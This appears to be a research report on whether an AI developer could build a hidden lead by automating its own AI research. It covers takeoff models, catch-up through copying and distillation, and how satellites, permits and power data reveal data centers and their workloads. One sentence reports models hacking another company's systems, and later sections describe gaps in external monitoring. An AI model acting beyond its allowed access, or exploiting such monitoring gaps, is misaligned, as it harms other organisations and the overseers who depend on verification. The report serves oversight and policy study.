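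Reed and Davidson disagree about how much real-world data a much better learner would need. Current practice supports Reed's view. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for them, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. But Davidson's argument is about a learning method that nobody has yet found, so evidence from today's models may not apply to it.

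If Reed is right, a developer could not keep its AI's abilities secret, because it would have to put its models to work in hospitals, law firms and factories and persuade the owners to share the results. Thousands of people would then know roughly what the AI could do. Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI that companies use only internally.

The need for customer data is a stronger argument against a secret project with no customers than against a well-known company with a secret model. Such a company could sell an older model, collect data from its use and train a better one that it kept to itself. Outsiders would know about the company and its products but underestimate its lead.

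A lead in narrow abilities might not need customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, and they think a self-sustaining acceleration in these is more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities. They expect it in fields where work is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Skill with software can already have serious effects outside a laboratory. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

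Economic growth could also help a developer get past its bottlenecks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation spreads fast enough. This kind of growth would be hard to keep secret because it depends on the rest of the economy.

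### Measurements from 2026

Most of the direct evidence on how far automation has gone comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades work from no AI involvement to full autonomy, puts the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 percent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines "leads" as completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI does large portions under close direction. None of the work was fully autonomous.

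According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages of July 2026. Claude researched how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. The index is therefore self-reported and rated by the company's own AI. It also measures who does the work rather than how fast the work goes. If AI did 26 percent of a job instantly and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

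Anthropic and METR both estimate the actual speed-up at a little under twofold, which is still too modest to rule out an elasticity of 0.5. A sustained pace three or four times the old one, without faster growth in compute, would be hard to explain with an elasticity that low.

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its researchers use AI. In September 2026 it said it had an automated "research intern", but this is its own assessment. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share must have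 started at 1 percent or less.

Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, that companies short of compute wouldn't let AI systems doing research freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. OpenAI has at least started to give such systems chips that it could have used for experiments, so it presumably thinks the extra labour is worth giving up those experiments. But people still direct the work, and Lambert's other point, that research depends on intuition about messy data, is harder to test with spending figures.

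Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers: the return on research effort, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better software. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without more people or chips. They set the first number at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They set the third at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The condition becomes

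1 × (gain in research effort per point) × 6.5 > 1

so each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

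The calculation is very sensitive to the assumed rate of software progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's author guesses, and research effort still triples, the first number rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If staff were really only twice as productive, the estimate would drop to about 4 percent, below the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, so an average over the past two years may understate the current value.

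Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI companies have much of the data that would improve this evidence. The paper asks them to publish the growth rate of their algorithmic efficiency and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. It found almost no public data on how much they spend running these systems.

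## How large a gap could open between leader and followers

Suppose none of these bottlenecks is severe, and one company automates its AI research four months before its nearest rival. The rival has as many chips and makes the same improvements in the same order, always four months late. If software doubles every d months, a time lead of τ (tau) months corresponds to a capability gap of

gap = 2^(τ/d)

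A developer with a four-month lead has software about 1.6 times as good as its rival's if software quality doubles every six months, 2.5 times as good if it doubles every three months, and 16 times as good if it doubles every month.

The formula treats d as fixed, but in a takeoff d would keep shrinking, and the leader would reach the faster doublings first. In the earlier example, where r = 1.2 and the first doubling takes a month, the leader's software is 32 times as good after four months, when the rival is just starting. Just over two months later, the leader's software has improved a thousandfold and the rival's less than sixfold. The gap has grown to about 180 times, though the time lead is still four months.

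Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to national economies. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country with eight times another's output keeps that ratio. If growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger country grows faster and the ratio keeps rising. The lead is temporary, because the leader eventually reaches the limits of technology and the others catch up. If AI software could improve at most a thousandfold, the rival in the example would reach that limit four months after the leader. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, and Forethought suggests it might do so by buying up most of the world's AI chips.

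### A simulated takeoff

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate a single developer from the day AI can do all of its research. The developer replaces each human researcher with 30 AI copies of equal ability, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies research labour by 900. Its compute stays constant, and nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal review. Before automation, software had been doubling every three months, with better abilities counted as extra copies of the AI. Software and compute had each contributed half of AI progress.

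The simulation draws four uncertain inputs at random from ranges. Automation initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The returns to software research, r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, and software reaches its limits after 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at the recent rate. Doubling labour raises the pace of progress by about 23 percent at the median.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that the company makes at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it makes at least ten years of progress. Because compute adds nothing, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. They estimate that three years of overall progress equals a thousandfold increase in effective compute. For comparison, GPT-2 preceded the first ChatGPT by three years, and ChatGPT preceded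 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by another three.

The simulation has no follower in it, but adding one is easy. A rival on the same path, four months behind, stands where the leader stood four months earlier, so the gap at any moment equals the leader's progress over the previous four months. The published probabilities therefore also describe how large the gap would get at its widest:

| Time lead | Gap reaches 3 years of progress | Gap reaches 10 years of progress |
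|---|---|---|
| Four months | about 40% | about 10% |
| One year | about 60% | about 20% |

Here "years of progress" means years at the recent overall rate. With the median speed-up of 8, software would double about every 11 days. A four-month lead would then be a factor of roughly 1,600 in the simulation's unit of software, but only about sixteen months of progress at that rate. The second figure probably gives a better idea of what the leader's AI could do that the rival's could not.

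These probabilities depend heavily on judgement. Five AI researchers estimated the initial speed-up, and their answers imply a factor of about 10 when they were asked for the total and about 28 when they were asked about each source of gains separately. A simple formula gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements. Their median r of 1.2 relies on large corrections of the same kind as Eth and Davidson's. To estimate the limits of software, they guessed that learning could improve on the human brain by 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, then lowered the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extreme.

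They write that the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". They are more confident in the rough conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as before and might be more than 10 times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works. Allowing for retraining time hardly changed the results. A version in which automation arrives gradually raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 percent, though it also used more favourable inputs.

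The most important assumption is probably that labour and compute substitute for each other with an elasticity of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, the ceiling of 2 worked out earlier would keep the initial speed-up at or below the bottom of the range, and the figures in the table would be far too high.

### Followers with fewer chips

A follower with fewer chips would run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so its software would improve more slowly than the leader's did. In the simulation's equations, with median inputs, the speed of software progress rises with the number of chips to the power 0.6, provided the company uses the extra chips for both AI researchers and experiments. A leader with ten times the follower's chips would therefore improve its software about four times as fast. If r stayed near 1, the leader's software would double four times while the follower's doubled once,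 opening an eightfold gap even if both companies automated their research on the same day.

The leading American companies are much closer together than that. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.4 times as much compute as Anthropic, which by the same rule would make it a little over 20 percent faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Google controls more AI computing power than any other company, so a smaller company that automated its research first could face a larger competitor that was catching up. Among these companies, when each one automates its research probably matters more than how many chips it has.

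Chinese companies face a larger shortage. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The article concludes that companies at this disadvantage probably can't make up for it by using their chips better. They have found clever ways to save compute, and small companies are freer to try risky ideas, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for talent. AI-run research could widen the gap even if the ratio of chips stayed fixed, because the company with more chips could run more copies of the best AI.

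Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the same argument more forcefully, claiming that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". It cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. It estimates that the American lead is now several months or more, and that better enforcement and a crackdown on copying might extend it to 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and is arguing for policies that would hold them back, so its forecast deserves some caution. If the forecast were right and software were doubling every month, even a 12-month lead would be a factor of about 4,000.

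### Copying ideas

Followers can copy some of what the leader discovers. Forethought finds this spread of technology the most convincing objection to its own argument, and thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop others copying. It expects a single company could prevent copying more easily, because a company is easier to coordinate than a country.

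Sometimes an announcement alone helps followers catch up. When OpenAI presented o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that performance improved when the model used more compute to answer. Forethought thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Several companies released reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less compute. Epoch AI describes another case, in which a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

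In both cases the developer had publicly shown what it had built. A company that kept quiet would give its rivals less to work from, unless they stole its methods or learned them from departing staff. Even rivals that knew the methods would usually need a new training run of about three months, and they might also have to work out which details mattered. MiniMax and Z.ai devote only a small share of their research spending to final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them much experimentation. The leader can also copy its followers by reading their papers and downloading their open models.

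A delay in copying that did little harm in the past could leave a follower far behind in a takeoff. If a follower reproduces each advance after seven months, it trails by a factor of 5 when software doubles every three months and by a factor of 128 when it doubles every month. The gap would grow unless the delay shrank as fast as the doubling time. Some of the delay might shrink that fast, because a follower with capable AI researchers could reconstruct a method from a few clues much faster than people can, and could shorten its training runs. But people wouldn't change jobs or hear about a rival's work any sooner, so copying would probably speed up less than discovery.

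### Learning from the leader's models

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets followers copy abilities without knowing the methods behind them. Epoch AI discusses the example of DeepSeek, which distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. The largest distilled model, with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored 62.1 percent, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 33.8 percent. On an easier mathematics test, the largest came within three points of R1.

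The savings from distillation vary widely from test to test. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that it can cut the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several times over, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to gather such data, and of using American models as tools in their own research.

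Both practices require access to the model. If a leader kept its best model for internal use, or offered it only to selected customers, followers would have to learn from an older one. Their models could then come close to the leader's public products while the leader's internal research moved further ahead. The leader would give up revenue from the withheld model, but might consider that worthwhile if the model was speeding up its research. Even with access, distillation has a limit, because strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error. Followers still have to build practice environments and pay for that training themselves.

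### How far open models trail

The best public measurement of catch-up compares open-weight models with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90 percent interval: 7 to 11). That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of about 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency, 8 points would correspond to about a 3.4-fold difference in efficiency.

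The four-month figure is a lenient measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

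The lag also differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. These tests are narrower, so they don't show that the general lag has grown since May. Open models also became more useful in practice over the summer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

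The leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer, and none of these figures measures the gap between them. In Epoch AI's May data, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about three points of one another, and their error ranges overlapped.

The index also covers only models with enough public test results, which in practice means released ones. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, is listed in the data as unreleased and has no score. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, so the true gap may be larger. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, an open model that matched it four months after release would be seven months behind.

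## What satellites, permits and power data reveal about new data centers

A company can keep its best model secret more easily than it can hide a new data center to run it. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they sit so close together that ordinary fans and air conditioners can't remove it. AI data centers therefore send the heat outdoors through large cooling units on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI's researchers count these units in overhead images and use the count to estimate the number of chips inside. They rely on open-source intelligence, meaning findings drawn from public or purchasable material such as satellite images, permits and company filings.

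### Finding a site and dating it

Most searches start with a written source. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers first learned of a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times. They knew the county but not the address, so they searched images of it until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. Sometimes a search turns up a different company's site. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers found buildings belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

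From above, a data center can look much like a warehouse. To tell them apart, the researchers look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation in the same place. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists study. Its author, a trained imagery analyst who also worked on Epoch AI's project, doubts that images alone are a good way to find data centers, because the buildings can look too generic.

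Analysts can date construction more easily once they know where the site is. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days, weather permitting. Each pixel is ten metres across, which is enough to show cleared ground and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of 30 centimetres or less to count cooling fans. Images that sharp are taken irregularly and can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars each.

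According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, workers began clearing land for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, in November 2021. The first building was running by April 2024, the second by November 2024 and the third probably by the end of June 2026. Epoch AI inferred these operating dates from the state of the buildings. By default, it assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

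Start dates inferred from satellite images can be wrong by months. At Meta's data center in Eagle Mountain, Utah, an image from September 2025 showed a few cooling fans turning. Moving blades leave coloured smears because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment. An image from May 2026 showed many fans turning and cars parked at the entrances. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* puts the start of operation in December 2025, 90 days after the first image, but the two images are consistent with any start date in a period of almost eight months.

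### From fans to chips

Each of the first two Omaha buildings has seven cooling towers, and each tower has two fans 5.5 metres across. Hot water from the building runs through the tower, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. Epoch AI estimates how much heat a tower can remove by using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model's inputs, such as the number of fans and their diameter, are visible from above. The model estimates that the fourteen towers can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat in total, or about 15 megawatts each.

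The next step is to find the power that the computing equipment uses, which the industry calls IT power:

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates 158 megawatts for the two buildings, which implies an overhead of about 1.33. The third building adds 79 megawatts, bringing the campus to 237. Epoch AI normally adds 20 percent for Google to cover electricity for cooling and lighting, so the whole campus could draw about 284 megawatts at its peak.

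The last step turns power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

The overhead for Google's own chips is 1.74. The researchers rarely know which chips are in a building, so they infer the type from what the owner had at the time, assuming chips go into service about three months after sale. They then convert the result into H100-equivalents.

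Google's three Omaha buildings use the same power but differ greatly in computing capacity. Epoch AI's figures imply about 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first, 48,000 in the second and 111,000 in the third, which opened when better chips were available, for a campus total of 199,000. If Google filled the third building entirely with TPUv7 chips, it would hold about 48,000 of them.

That total could be a long way off. Product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity may be as much as twice the model's estimate or as little as half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice, and it expects a given estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. If the assumptions about chips are right, any error in the cooling estimate carries straight through to the result:

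| Omaha campus, three buildings | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 237 | 199,000 |
| Within a factor of 1.4 | 169–332 | 142,000–279,000 |
| Within a factor of 2 | 119–474 | 100,000–398,000 |

*Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft document for the site's air permit from Nebraska's environment department (NDEE), lists the same fourteen towers, with a maximum flow of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the usual industry conversion, that flow carries away about 212 megawatts of heat, within 1 percent of the model's figure for the first two buildings.

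The match is not conclusive. Epoch AI tuned its model using reference data from known sites, so the comparison may not be fully independent. The conversion also implicitly assumes that the water cools by about 5.6°C in the tower. If it cooled by twice as much, the same flow would remove twice the heat.

The backup generators are a better check because they don't depend on the cooling model. The fact sheet covers 81 large diesel engines for the two buildings. At the roughly 40 percent efficiency typical of large diesels, they could supply about 235 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the buildings need about 190 megawatts at their peak. If the true figure were twice that, the generators could cover only about 60 percent of it, and if it were half, Google would have bought more than twice the backup it needed. Either is possible, and some sites do have much less backup than peak power,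 but a figure near Epoch AI's estimate seems more likely.

Assumptions about chips are another source of error. For the first two buildings, Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* has shown 108,000 H100-equivalents at 158 megawatts, while the directory's September 2026 entry gives 88,000 at the same power. Misidentifying equipment causes bigger errors. When the researchers applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the units were actually air-cooled condensers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious external fans, although one of them can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

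### Permits, substations and power records

Most American data centers need an air permit because their backup generators pollute. A permit application can reveal planned buildings before construction starts. In the public notice *Westwood Solutions LLC*, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposed in July 2026 to allow 24 more cooling towers and 76 more main generators at the Omaha campus. If the new towers match the old ones, they could cool about 270 megawatts of IT equipment. Epoch AI, judging mainly from the amount of cleared land, expects two more buildings totaling 158 megawatts. Seven of the new towers may belong to the third building, but the other seventeen could still cool about 190 megawatts. The notice therefore suggests a somewhat larger expansion than the satellite images do. The permits name Westwood Solutions, so an investigator first has to connect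 that company with Google.

Substations help show how much power the grid can deliver. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image of Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, with one substation marked as 8 megawatts and a planned one as 150. The Federation of American Scientists study identifies a third substation about the same size as the planned one, which suggests another 150 megawatts. In May 2025, the utility also gave the extra supply as 150 megawatts, and the total as 300.

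Requests for a grid connection may come earlier than any of this evidence. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) reports that the average wait for power in the United States is four years, while the shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build. But a request doesn't mean anyone will build. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers seek power without firm construction plans. Treating every request as a future site would therefore give early warning but also many false alarms.

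Records of actual consumption would be more useful, but outsiders can learn how much water or power a particular data center uses only if its owner discloses it, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*. Plans sometimes become public through other parties. Grist reports that documents from a private meeting of a Nebraska public power district describe a proposed Google data center with its own gas plant and a demand of 1,000 to 3,000 megawatts.

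Long waits for a grid connection give companies a reason to generate their own power, which makes grid records less complete. At the Goodnight campus in Texas, four buildings use the grid and two run entirely on gas turbines at the site, according to *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion*. An investigator with only the utility's records would miss those two buildings. The turbines appear in the air permit instead, so when companies generate power on site, the environmental regulator holds much of the evidence that the utility would otherwise have.

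Investigators also have to check permits in neighboring states. Epoch AI notes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2, its second Memphis site, possibly because approval would be faster there. A search limited to Tennessee permits would have missed the turbines.

### Where images and paperwork disagreed

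The Federation of American Scientists study compares images with official records and announcements for two sites. At the first Colossus site, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, which the study calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines.

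Photographs taken from a plane, on a flight commissioned for the purpose, exposed the extra turbines. According to the study, satellite images could have shown the same thing. Either way, someone had to suspect that the permit was wrong and pay for a picture.

The other case is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before supports this. Fenced construction yards were already visible in May, five months before the first official announcement of the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed that workers had not finished the foundations. In August the steelwork was still only nearing completion. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also first promised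 that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

Khazna's announcement overstated the project's progress, which is a problem for investors and customers but doesn't hide a lead. The Memphis case is closer to a hidden lead, because anyone who relied on the permit would have thought xAI had fewer than half the turbines it had. But xAI had publicised the data center, so outsiders knew where to look.

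### How much of the world the catalogue covers

When Epoch AI launched its catalogue in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that the catalogue covered 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 78 percent. Much of the rest may be at sites that nobody has tried to hide. The catalogue mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which attract too little attention for the researchers to find but together could hold a significant amount of computing power.

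Coverage outside the United States is limited. Globaïa's *The Build-out* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86, whereas Epoch AI has listed 15 in Texas alone. Local governments in other countries often don't put permits online, and buildings there can look different from American ones. In China, for example, substations are often indoors.

Images still reveal much about a Chinese site once someone knows where it is. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from an official ceremony and the first clearing of land in October 2023 to about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026. In seven high-resolution images, the researchers could see turning fans and, in one, what appeared to be steam above the cooling towers. A local government announcement helped them estimate when the next building would open.

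Ownership can be harder to establish. In nearby Ulanqab, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 megawatts of IT power at a campus whose chips are only "possibly" ByteDance's. Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) cites official statistics showing that data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, or about 920 megawatts on average. That was 85 percent more than a year earlier, which shows a rapid build-out. But the city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, and the total doesn't show which company is behind the growth.

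### How much warning a build-out gives

Large sites usually take long enough to build for outsiders to notice. The American sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power, though these times are partly based on projections. Chips start running well before that, because companies open these sites in stages. The time from the first clearing of land to the first working building was about 28 months at Omaha, 26 at Eagle Mountain and 20 at Horinger.

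The useful warning is shorter, because it starts only when somebody recognises what the building is for. The dates at Omaha show how much depends on which clue comes first:

| Clue at Omaha | When it appeared | Time before that building ran |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing, building 1 | November 2021 | 28 months |
| State construction permit, building 1 | March 2023 | 12 months |
| First fans on cooling towers, building 3 | October 2025 | 8 months |
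| First three cooling towers, building 2 | July 2024 | under 4 months |

Cleared land could become almost anything, so the 28 months would help only someone who already knew about Google's plans. The permit identifies the site as a data center and describes its generators, so a year is a reasonable estimate of the warning that someone reading the permits would get of a large new American site. An observer who had only satellite images and waited for distinctive cooling equipment would have four to eight months. That range is probably the better estimate for a country without public permits, though a ceremony or an official announcement can add a lot to it.

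Some projects move much faster. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. At Omaha's second building, 113 days passed between the image of the first cooling towers and the estimated start of operation, so the whole Colossus build took only nine days longer. On a project this fast, a few weeks' delay in getting a clear image or finding the right permit would use up much of the warning time.

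A company can also expand a known site. Meta's Prometheus began in 2017 as a conventional data center, and Meta repurposed it for AI in early 2025. GlobeSt cites an expected rise from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026. Satellite images would show the new cooling equipment, but no new site would draw attention to it.

Replacing old chips is even harder to detect. Epoch AI projects that Omaha's fifth building, due in 2028, will hold about 400,000 H100-equivalents on the same 79 megawatts that supported 40,000 in the first. If Google later refitted the first building with the newer chips, its computing power could rise about tenfold without more cooling towers. Analysts who track chip purchases might allow for this, but satellite images would not show it directly.

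All these warnings concern new hardware, and a software-only takeoff could finish before a new data center is built. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, software improved a thousandfold in a little over six months. If the company had started work on a new campus on the first day and built at the pace of Omaha or Eagle Mountain, the site would still be more than a year from opening when the software reached that level. All the research would have taken place in data centers that were already running.

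## What outsiders can tell about the work inside a known data center

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts with their servers, and wants ten times the effective compute. It could buy another 900,000 and raise the site's power to about 1.3 gigawatts. At Epoch AI's assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, the expansion would cost about $44 billion. Chips as efficient as those in Google's third Omaha building would need about 640 megawatts, but they would still fill eight buildings of that size.

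The company could also improve its software. If efficiency triples every year, the rate assumed in many older estimates, a tenfold gain takes 25 months (log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years). If automated research makes progress five times as fast, the same gain takes five months.

| Route to ten times the effective compute | Time needed | Extra power |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 more H100s | 1 to 3.6 years of construction | about 1,170 megawatts |
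| Software improving threefold a year | 25 months | none |
| The same, with research twice as fast | 13 months | none |
| The same, with research five times as fast | 5 months | none |

The construction times are for American sites that reach a gigawatt. If software normally improves tenfold a year, the 25 months fall to 12 and the five months to less than two and a half.

Ten times the chips can run ten times as many experiments and serve ten times as many customers, whereas software that trains a model with less compute may not reduce the compute needed to run the finished model. But better software leaves the site itself unchanged, so outsiders would have to notice a change in what the chips were doing.

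### How training, experiments and customer service differ

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results and then start the next step together. They draw more power while calculating than while exchanging results, so the power rises and falls about once a second. In published measurements, the drop is around 30 percent. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a site's power can briefly fall to 20 to 25 percent of its full level while the run saves a copy of the model or waits for slow chips. Averaged over an hour, however, a training run looks like a steady heavy load that lasts for days or months.

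The power used to serve customers varies with when they use the service. In the simulations in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), a site's consumption had clear daily, weekly and seasonal patterns, but at 80 percent utilization the load often reached its maximum and leveled off. On an hourly meter, an overloaded service could therefore look much like a training run. Such overload may well be common, since Anthropic says that demand for its models exceeds its compute.

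Research experiments are harder to recognise because they are mostly small and run out of step with one another. If a site replaced one big training run with a hundred equal experiments, their power swings would partly cancel, leaving a total swing about a tenth as large. AI agents doing research are also hard to distinguish from a model serving customers, because both generate text and code. Agents can run around the clock, so a site that gave them more of its chips might use more power at night, but selling cheap overnight processing would have the same effect.

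Network traffic distinguishes training from serving customers more clearly. After each training step the chips exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's internal numbers, which takes very fast links. Text going to and from customers takes far less capacity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could allow fast links within a group of 128 chips but only slow links out of it. The group could then answer customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This restriction would not affect experiments small enough to fit on 128 chips.

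### Who can measure what

Most of this traffic stays inside the building, as do the most detailed power readings, so what an observer can learn depends mainly on how close they can get to the chips.

| Observer | What they can measure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Every job, chip and link | What each chip is doing and how good the results are |
| A cloud provider that rents out the chips | Billing data, readings from the chips, its own network | How many chips a customer uses, and often whether it is training |
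| The electricity utility | Power drawn by the whole site | Total load and daily rhythm, and the training cycle if the meter is fast enough |
| An inspector on site | Power probes and network taps | Training or other work, chip by chip |
| A thermal satellite | Heat from cooling units and substations | Whether a building is running |

Cloud providers are the best-placed outsiders. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that they already collect useful data for billing. For example, a customer who rents many chips joined by a very fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic and also compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Contracts may forbid providers to use what they see, but a government could ask them for it.

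Utilities can sometimes trace electrical behaviour to a particular site without going inside. Over several months in 2022 and 2023, grid sensors in Northern Virginia recorded a data center load oscillating at 14 to 15 cycles a second. Mughees and colleagues report that, in an investigation dated 2025, the utility Dominion Energy traced the oscillation to one of several campuses on the same substations. Dominion was looking into a grid problem, and finding the campus is much easier than working out what its computers were calculating.

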